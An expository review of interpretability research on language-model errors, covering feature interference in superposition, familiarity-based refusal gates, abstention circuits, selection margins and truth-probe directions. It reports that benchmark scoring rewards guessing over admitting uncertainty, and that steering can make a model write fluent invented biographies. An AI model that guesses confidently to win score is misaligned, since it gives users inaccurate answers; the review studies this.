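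Overlapping features cause errors when they are active together. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1. The network can recover either one when it is active alone, but if both are active at the same strength, they cancel and the network can recover neither.

In general, if all directions have length one, the dot product of the hidden state with the direction of feature *i* is

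reading of *i* = strength of *i* + sum over other features *j* of (strength of *j* × cosine between *i* and *j*)

The sum over other features is the interference. Suppose a text is about a river, not finance, so "river" has strength 2 and "finance" has strength 0. The reading for "finance" is 0.6 if the cosine between their directions is 0.3, and 0.2 if the cosine is 0.1. A later layer that treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign of finance makes an error only in the first case. A cosine of 0.3 is not extreme for the toy networks, since the directions to neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31.

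A layer can avoid the error even when features overlap. It can subtract 0.3 times the river direction from the finance direction and rescale the result to read "finance" without interference from "river". At this overlap, a cosine of 0.3, the corrected reading is only 5 per cent more sensitive to noise, but at a cosine of 0.9 it would be 2.3 times as sensitive. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear readings can cancel every overlap at once.

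The feature directions in a real model are not known in advance, so researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents this method as a way to separate features in superposition. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that an encoder turns each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the state from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping most of the numbers at or near zero. Each number is a candidate feature, and the matching column of the decoder gives its direction. To interpret a feature, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, or steer the model with its direction. Some features seem to indicate whether the model has information about an entity, which is more relevant to the rival view that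 errors occur because the answer was missing.

### Adversarial Concept Search

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use overlap to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. They start from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that shows when a short list of measurements is enough to recover a longer list that is mostly zeros. Exact recovery is possible without noise even if the feature directions overlap, but when there is noise, guaranteeing recovery requires more dimensions as the overlap grows. They argue that real models decode their features imperfectly, so failures should become more common as overlap increases. The guarantee motivates this prediction but does not imply it, because recovery can succeed where the guarantee doesn't apply.

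The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on examples of each concept separately, and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. Subtract from each state the average state of its cluster of similar prompts.
3. Represent each concept by one of these centred states, an average of several, or a set of directions.
4. Compute a score called compositional interference for every combination of concepts.
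5. Rank the combinations from the highest score to the lowest, and expect the most failures at the top.

For a combination represented by *n* vectors, the score is

compositional interference = largest value over *i* of (1/*n*) × sum over *j* of |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

The sum includes each vector's cosine with itself, which is 1. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.3 therefore score 0.65 and two with a cosine of 0.1 score 0.55, but only the ranking of these scores matters.

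Lu and colleagues don't use sparse autoencoders, because these add assumptions. Their vectors are hidden states or derived from hidden states, and each may mix several features, so the link to individual features in superposition is an inference.

They tested the method on three tasks. One was SCAN, an artificial language in which a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4 to 80 per cent of the possible commands, then tested them on new ones.

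The second task was answering two-step questions, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The two vectors came from the separate questions "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". The third task was recalling facts in ten languages other than English. A vector from the English version of the question represented the fact, and a set of directions computed from ordinary text represented the language. In both of these tasks, the researchers kept only questions whose parts the model could already answer, so missing knowledge of the parts doesn't explain the failures.

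The method predicts which combinations the model will fail on without running the model on them. But it still depends partly on such tests, because Lu and colleagues chose the layer using a validation set of 10 per cent of the combined examples. A developer with no combined examples would need another way to choose the layer.

### How well the angles predicted failures

Lu and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged combinations that fail, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The baseline is the overall failure rate, which is about what a random ranking would score. The table gives all the results for two-step questions, but only the largest and smallest gains for the other tasks. The SCAN rows leave out models that got almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

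| Task and model | Baseline | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 32 dimensions, 16% of commands | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

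Across three models and ten languages, the ranking beat the baseline in every case except Qwen in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-based fact with a language. In that case, the angle between the two would not matter.

The consistency is impressive, but the predictions for individual questions are weak. On two-step questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because any ranking with some information about difficulty would do better. An obvious alternative baseline is the model's confidence on the two separate questions, which also requires no combined input.

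Centring the states within clusters is essential because hidden states group mainly by prompt type and task family, and these groupings dominate the raw cosines. Without centring, the score for Llama's two-step questions fell from 0.873 to 0.778, slightly below the baseline, and the correlation with correct answers changed from −0.21 to +0.18.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose accuracy in one group of questions falls from 20 to 10 per cent as raw cosines rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and in another group falls from 60 to 50 per cent as cosines rise from 0.8 to 0.9. More overlap goes with more failures within each group, but accuracy is higher overall for the questions with high cosines. Subtracting each cluster's average removes the offset between groups.

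Lu and colleagues identified the clusters in the main Llama experiments by looking at plots. They used an automatic clustering method for the other models and got similar results, so the success doesn't seem to depend on picking clusters by hand. It's less clear what the centred angles mean for the mechanism. Later layers receive the whole state, including the part that centring removes, so centring is justified only if those layers largely ignore the shared part, and better predictions are indirect evidence that they do.

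### Tracing associated concepts through the layers

In the river example, interference makes a related but wrong concept look active. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) try to observe a wrong concept taking over as the model processes a prompt. They argue that concepts that often occurred together in training pull the hidden state toward a group of associated concepts that doesn't fit the context. For example, a prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model gave Elon Musk a much higher probability.

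At each layer, the method applies the logit lens to the end of the prompt and keeps the highest-scoring words as concepts. It then draws weighted arrows between them. To weight the arrow from concept *v* to concept *w*, it replaces the prompt token that most supports *v* with an unrelated one and measures how much the final probability of *w* falls.

The method computes these arrows by changing a token in the prompt, not the concept *v* inside the model. If the same token gives the most support to two concepts, their arrows to every other concept are identical. The map therefore shows which prompt tokens affect the output, but not whether one concept displaced another.

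A summary score tracks how well the state fits the context. The researchers divide the retrieved concepts into those that suit the intended meaning and those that suit a competing one, then calculate

contextual alignment = total |cosine| with suitable concepts / total |cosine| with all retrieved concepts

In one prompt, the word "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank, but Qwen3-0.6B answered as if it meant a financial institution. The retrieved concepts still centred on rivers and water at layer 15, but had shifted to money and finance by layers 23 and 27. Bhatia and colleagues place the "semantic inversion" at the point where the score falls below 0.8, although the suitable concepts still have most of the alignment there.

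The score at the last layer had a correlation of −0.863 with errors, measured over 750 examples per model on four models with up to about a billion parameters. This result is close to the trivial claim that every error is a displacement, because the score uses the same unembedding vectors that determine the logits. A correlation at an early layer would be more informative. Computing the score also requires knowing the right interpretation in advance.

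Bhatia and colleagues also used language models to rate how faithfully different methods explained the errors. Their method averaged 0.71, and the best alternative, causal tracing, averaged 0.59. But the judges received only the prompt, the answers and the explanation, so their ratings could reflect whether an explanation was plausible but not whether it described what happened inside the model. The evidence for the proposed cause is indirect, because the researchers inferred the influence of co-occurrences in the training data without measuring how often the concepts occurred together.

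### A cause that exists before the error

Distributional Semantics Tracing follows a state through a particular run, so it resembles the accounts of errors as paths. Adversarial Concept Search instead makes a claim about the angles between feature directions, which training fixes and which stay the same from one prompt to the next. If such an angle causes an error, researchers can predict the error before the model processes the question, and these predictions offer a general test of the geometric accounts. The direction, path and region accounts mostly need a hidden state or vector from the answer itself.

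On the interference view, a feature can be misread from a correct hidden state. When only "river" is active, the hidden state is twice the river direction, as it should be, but the reading for "finance" is 0.6 instead of 0. There may be no abnormal state for a detector to find, and moving the state to reduce the "finance" reading would also disturb the representation of "river".

### Whether the angle makes a combination hard

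Combinations with overlapping features may be hard for a reason other than the overlap. The most serious possibility is that a pair's rarity in training affects both its angle and its difficulty. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, while features that never occurred together got opposite directions. Opposite directions have an absolute cosine of 1, so a rare pair would have a high interference score. The model would also have been trained on few examples that combine that pair, and might fail for that reason alone.

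Evidence from other models supports both parts of this explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between features in networks trained from different random starting points. The average correlation between networks' patterns of angles was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. In the correlated case, the statistics of the data had therefore largely determined the geometry. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models combining images and text were much more accurate on pairs of concepts that often occurred together in training.

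Lu and colleagues tested this objection on SCAN, where they knew the whole training set. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with correct answers than the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence did. But the reported correlations for frequency and co-occurrence were also negative, so commands made of more common concepts failed more often. The objection predicts the opposite. This may have happened because long commands use the most common words. These measures are therefore a poor test of whether rarity makes a combination hard. Lu and colleagues had no comparable counts for the large models.

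They also trained networks on identical data from different random starting points, kept 75, and used each network's interference ranking to predict the failures of every network. If the data fully determined which commands were hard, a network's own ranking should predict its failures no better than the other networks' rankings do. On average, a network's own ranking came 42nd out of 75, counting from the worst, compared with the 38th place expected by chance. This difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), so the angles contain some information specific to each network. But a network's own ranking beat another network's only about 55 per cent of the time, which suggests that much of the predictive information comes from the shared data.

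Longer commands could score higher and fail more often, but the relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts. It was weaker for commands with two concepts, the simplest case of interference. In many of those failures, the model got an operator wrong, such as by producing three jumps for "jump twice".

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that models made more errors or were less confident on visual tasks when the vectors for the colours or shapes involved had a higher cosine similarity. Replacing one colour's vector with another's could make a model describe a red flower as blue, so the vectors do affect its answers. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of similarity in the images, because red and orange are harder to tell apart than red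 and blue for any system that represents colour accurately.

Overlap can also prevent errors. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of words that appeared together in Wikipedia passages. The networks placed related words close together, so the presence of "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". In the earlier example, suppose the text does concern finance, but only at a strength of 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.5, but the river's contribution raises the reading to 1.0 and makes the result correct. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from interference that reflects real relations in the data.

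Compositional interference counts both kinds of overlap as harmful and also ignores the sign of the cosine, although a positive overlap can create a false signal and a negative one can hide a true signal. In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy on two-step questions did not rise steadily as overlap fell within roughly the top tenth of the ranking, as it would if more overlap always did more harm. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these highly similar concepts may reinforce each other.

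## The rival view that the answer is missing, held back or outvoted

Wrong answers can have causes other than a misplaced or misread hidden state. The model may never have learned the fact, and its training may have rewarded guessing over abstaining. A mechanism that normally makes it decline unfamiliar questions may have failed. Or the right answer may have had some support inside the model, but less than a wrong one.

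### Missing facts and rewarded guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training on text produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The judge receives either a sample from the training distribution or a random member of *E*, with equal chance. Any language model can serve as the judge if we accept a text whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

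error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − miscalibration

The miscalibration is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid texts, the training distribution gives some probability to texts below that threshold, and a well-calibrated model must give those texts about the same total probability. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must fall on errors.

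Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so the miscalibration is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

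Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that the error rate cannot be much lower than this share. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. One correction term in the theorem is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. It is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for 100 million, so the bound is useful only for large datasets. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know".

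The bound is informative only if miscalibration is small, and initial training tends to make it small. Miscalibration equals the rate at which the training loss changes when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, so if it isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to missing facts and others to a model that fits the task poorly. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one.

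A system could avoid hallucination by answering only from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", so they consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. They explain its persistence after further training by the way benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, an answer with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c*. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score becomes

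*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The theorem applies to systems that sample answers in proportion to their probability. Always taking the most probable answer would remove some errors, but almost none on unseen birthdays. The argument about benchmarks is less secure because it shows that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but not how much any model hallucinates because it was trained to improve those scores.

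### Familiar names and default refusal

Chat models do decline some questions, so incentives alone cannot explain which ones they answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal inside the model that might make the difference. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the end of each name into candidate features, and scored each feature by

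separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, which excluded features that worked only for, say, films. They found a feature for unknown entities the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature to "Michael Joordan".

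Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals on questions about unknown entities, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced them much more. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so adding them was a strong intervention. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to a signal that already existed.

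The same signal affects recall. Some attention heads copy an entity's attributes to the position where the model answers, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to well-known names. So if the model misclassified a known name as unknown, it might fail to retrieve a fact it had stored.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for known entities suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features because the name is unfamiliar, and the model responds with an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers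 "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This gate can fail when a question contains a familiar name but asks for an unfamiliar fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. By the same reasoning, a model might answer "Sydney" because "Australia" is a familiar name, whether or not it has stored the capital. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

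Refusal training has a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a Llama model learned to refuse questions where its errors were not based on associations with the subject. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of questions where a learned association produced the error.

### How far the gate explains abstention

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured how refusals in Gemma-4-12B change with the strength of a familiarity signal. The signal's direction was the difference between the model's average state for well-known Polish athletes and its average state for obscure and invented ones. Pushing states toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals for the well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing them toward "familiar" lowered refusals for the obscure and invented athletes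 from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. Pushing states the same distance in random directions never produced a refusal, and at these strengths it reduced the output to nonsense.

A second direction, taken from a later layer, separated refusals from answers. Pushing against it halved refusals for obscure and invented athletes, but pushing toward it did not make the model refuse to answer about well-known ones. The two directions had a cosine of only −0.14, so familiarity and refusal are different signals.

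Other models have the familiarity signal, but it does not lead them to refuse. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B did not refuse once in 1,600 answers each, although probes on their hidden states distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Even in Gemma, refusal depends on more than familiarity, since it refused 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people but only 3 per cent for real cities. The steering vector may also include popularity or the form of the name, and Brzezinka applied it throughout the answer. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can control refusal, but not that it normally does.

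If wrong answers come from a faulty gate, a probe for wrong answers might be detecting only the state of that gate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on a probe that treated wrong answers and refusals as one class. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe outperformed predictions from the prompt alone by 24.9 percentage points on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and by 21.3 points on TriviaQA. With refusals left out, its lead fell to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. About 83 per cent of the lead on each set therefore came from separating right from wrong among attempted answers.

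A probe trained only to detect refusals also beat the prompt-based predictions, by 18.4 and 25.4 points. The paper concludes that Llama has two independent signals, one for correctness and one for abstention, while a single refusal direction better describes Qwen3. Two successful probes do not prove that the model uses either signal. But if a gate fully explained Llama's errors, leaving out refusals should have removed most of the correctness probe's lead.

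*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its answer helps to identify right answers but barely distinguishes wrong answers from answers to questions that the model should not have attempted.

### A contest between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe abstention as a contest between logits. Just before the model writes its first token, they compute

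commit-abstain margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about unanswerability. But 27 per cent of those questions still had a margin of zero or more, and the models answered anyway.

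Since logits are sums, the margin splits into a contribution from each attention head and feedforward block. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open or close all the gates, and kept the components whose gates resisted it, a median of 5.2 per cent. Contributions toward answering built up over about the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. They then turned sharply negative if the model correctly abstained, but if it wrongly answered, they kept rising until 90 per cent depth. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain arrives late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier build-up.

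One of their own tests complicates this conclusion. Removing the components labelled "commitment-promoting" should have made the models abstain more, but it turned abstentions into answers far more often than the reverse (31.7 against 3.4 per cent). The way components are labelled probably explains this result. A component gets the label if it raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so a component that mainly lowers the margin on unanswerable questions can qualify. Removing such a component would weaken abstention. These components do affect the decision, but they do not divide neatly into early ones that support answering and late ones that support abstaining.

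Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent but raised needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack necessary information, so it does not explain why a model gives "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" as the answer to a normal question.

### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, study that choice. They define the selection margin as

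*M* = *z*ₐ − *z*_b

Here *z*ₐ is the logit of the right answer's first token, and *z*_b is the highest logit of any other content token, meaning one that contains a letter or digit. The right token ranks above every other content token if *M* is positive. In the earlier Canberra example, both wrong states have a margin of −0.5.

They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. A question counted as a failure if another content token outranked the right one. To check whether the right answer had been present earlier, they applied the logit lens to the layers between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through each model. They called a failure readable if the right token's best score in those layers beat the best score of every decoy. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind.

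The right answer was readable by this test in 23 to 42 per cent of failures. A probe trained to pick out right answers gave 27 to 31 per cent, while a control probe trained on random labels gave 10 to 15 per cent, about the 11 per cent expected by chance with nine candidate tokens. The logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens all agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures. A readable answer may not be close to becoming the model's output, because it has to rank above only the decoys and not the whole vocabulary.

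### Raising the support for the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson then asked whether failures would succeed if the right token had as much support as it usually has in correct answers. Let *h* be the final state after normalisation, *w*ₐ and *w*_b the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, and *u* the vector *w*ₐ scaled to length one. The support for the right answer is the dot product *h* · *u*. To set it to a target *T*, they replace *h* with

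*h* + (*T* − *h* · *u*)*u*

The right token's logit becomes *T*|*w*ₐ|. The competitor's logit changes too if the two unembedding vectors overlap, and becomes *z*_b + (*T* − *h* · *u*)(*u* · *w*_b). Subtracting the first new logit from the second gives the competitor's excess:

excess = *z*_b + (*T* − *h* · *u*)(*u* · *w*_b) − *T*|*w*ₐ|

The competitor still scores higher than the right token if the excess is positive. If it is negative, the right token scores higher than that competitor, although a third token could still come first.

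This formula separates the two errors in the Canberra example. The target is 2, the support for "Canberra" in the correct state. For the state (0.5, 1), the excess is 1 − 2 = −1, so the edit restores "Canberra". For (2, 2.5), the support for "Canberra" is already 2, the excess is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and "Sydney" still wins. The edit can also fail if the vectors for the two answers overlap. If the vector for "Sydney" were (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), the state (0.5, 1) would still give "Sydney" a logit of 1. But raising the support for "Canberra" by 1.5, to 2, would also raise the logit for "Sydney" by 1.2, to 2.2, so "Sydney" would still win.

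For each model, the target was the median support among its own successes. The table gives the results as percentages of failures.

| Model | Readable by logit lens | Positive excess | First token recovered | Full answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 15.1 | 84.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 16.1 | 83.0 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 16.4 | 83.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.3 | 7.3 | 92.2 | 35.1 |
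| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 | 9.0 | 90.7 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 9.2 | 90.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 9.7 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 33.9 |

A random push of the same length recovered at most 0.6 per cent of failures. Setting the competitor's support to its usual level in successes, while leaving the right answer's support unchanged, recovered only 3 to 8 per cent. No failure with a positive excess recovered, which follows from the algebra.

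These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code normalised the final state twice, and for one model the resulting logits matched the model's actual top token only 16 per cent of the time. After the correction, agreement was at least 96 per cent in all eight models. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their earlier claim that some models fail because the right answer is weak and others because the competitor is strong, and they now apply that distinction to individual questions. In five newer Qwen3 models, the results still differ by size. The edit recovered 47 per cent of first tokens in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 85 per cent in the largest (14 billion).

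The high recovery rates don't show that the right answer was present before the edit, because the edit adds the right answer. Adding a random vector is a weak control, since in a space with thousands of dimensions it barely changes any particular token's logit. A better control would raise a wrong answer of the same type, such as "Melbourne", to the same level. If the model then output "Melbourne" as often as it outputs "Canberra" after the original edit, the recovery rate would not be evidence that the model had stored the right answer.

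Readable failures were no easier to repair than unreadable ones. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. This comparison is provisional because the code matched records by question text, which sometimes repeats. But the newer Qwen3 runs, which avoid that problem, gave results in the same direction.

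Most full answers are wrong even when the first token is right. The edit affects only one step, and the model generates the remaining tokens without it. Some names also share a first token, so the model can start correctly and complete the wrong name.

Part of the competitor's advantage seems to come from word frequency. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all questions and found that this average state already favoured the competitor in 67 to 82 per cent of failures. The average state's logits correlated with token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57. "Sydney" could therefore start ahead of "Canberra" if it is the more common token. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered only 2 to 5 per cent of failures, so frequency explains few errors on its own.

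### Two formats of one question

Questions that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another are more direct evidence that it has stored the answer. Ruscio and Thompson asked the same questions in four formats, using "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:", for example. They found between 18 and 45 questions per model that it got right in one format and wrong in another.

They then copied the state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, just before the final quarter of the layers. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the copied state came from a different question. Both results are to be expected, because a state copied this late already carries much of the support for the answer from its own run.

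Copying components separately is more informative because the rest of the failing run stays in place. Copying only the late feedforward outputs recovered 50 to 90 per cent, against at most 10 per cent for outputs from a different question. Copying only the late attention outputs recovered 24 to 64 per cent, but this was significantly better than the different-question control in only two of the eight models. Copying outputs from the middle layers recovered 39 to 74 per cent, so the difference in support begins well before the unembedding, where the right answer loses.

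These pairs make up only 4 to 9 per cent of the 500 questions searched per model. For most failures, none of the four formats produced a correct answer. Changing the format is a narrow test, and Kim and colleagues' paraphrases might recover more answers, but the low figure is consistent with the models never having learned many of the facts.

### Where the rivalry is real

The statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues is compatible with any account of the hidden state. A model with no record of a birthday still passes through some state before it writes a date, and Liang and colleagues' basin absence is one proposal for what that state looks like. The argument conflicts with a displacement account only if that account also assumes that the model had a correct state to return to.

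The gate explanation uses geometric tools, since familiarity is a direction and steering along it changes behaviour, but this direction tracks whether the model recognises the subject, not whether its answer is true. If a familiar name is enough to switch off refusal, the familiarity signal can be accurate even when the answer is false. For example, the signal for "Australia" should be the same whether the model goes on to write "Canberra" or "Sydney", while a truth direction should distinguish the two answers.

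The selection margin is a geometric quantity. Leaving out any constants, it equals *h* · (*w*ₐ − *w*_b), and its sign shows which side of the boundary between two tokens the final state *h* lies on. The relevant direction depends on the pair of tokens, so this account differs from the view that all errors share a direction. For example, the direction for "Canberra" against "Sydney" differs from the one for "Naypyidaw" against "Yangon", so adding the same shift to both states could lower one margin and raise the other. The account also does not require a basin, because a competitor can win by half a logit without later layers trapping the state.

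All three explanations can apply to the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Training data that rarely mentions the capital could leave only weak support for "Canberra", the familiar name "Australia" could switch off refusal, and "Sydney" could then get more support than "Canberra". The explanations differ on whether the support for "Canberra" was weak or absent.

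## Whether there is one direction of truth or many

Measuring error as distance along a direction works only if the direction means the same thing for every statement. If the direction of truth differs between capital cities and sums, the distance measured for "Sydney" as Australia's capital can't be compared with the distance for 7 × 8 = 54. The mean shifts that Lee and colleagues computed from different datasets were nearly orthogonal, but there could still be a general direction that no single dataset reveals. The usual test is to train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the new false statements above the true ones.

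### A general direction and one that flips

Early probes failed this test on the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by proposing two directions instead of one. In their model, the hidden state at the end of a statement is

state ≈ topic average + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P does the same when a statement is affirmative, but negation reverses it, so that it then points toward the false statements.

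Affirmative statements can't reveal the difference between the two, because *p* is always 1. If the probe is the difference between the average true state and the average false state, it points along *t*_G + *t*_P. Negated statements differ along *t*_G − *t*_P, so the probe's success on them depends on the sign of

(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

In the table, *t*_G is (1, 0) and *t*_P is either short, at (0, 0.5), or long, at (0, 2). The scores are dot products with the affirmative probe, and a positive score means "true".

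| Statement | State, short *t*_P | Score | State, long *t*_P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital (true) | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Sydney is the capital (false) | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Sydney is not the capital (true) | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Canberra is not the capital (false) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

With the short *t*_P the probe copes with negation, and with the long one it gets every negated statement wrong.

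Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. A detector based on *t*_G classified statements on a topic left out of training with 93.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as logistic regression trained on affirmative and negated statements (94.5 per cent). It did better than logistic regression on material less like the training statements, scoring 75.1 per cent against 70.2 on statements joined by "and" or "or", and 95 per cent against 79 on 104 replies that a Llama model wrote in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The prompt in those scenarios usually gives the model the fact it then denies, so they test the detection of lies more than of mistakes.

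Bürger and colleagues used "universal" partly to mean that the same two directions appeared in Gemma, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. But their paper also contained evidence of narrower directions. After they removed both *t*_G and *t*_P, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

### Detectors trained on the models' own answers

Results were less encouraging when researchers used answers the models had generated themselves. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained error detectors on four models and ten datasets, and found that a detector trained on one task worked on another only if the two tasks called for similar skills. It concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth.

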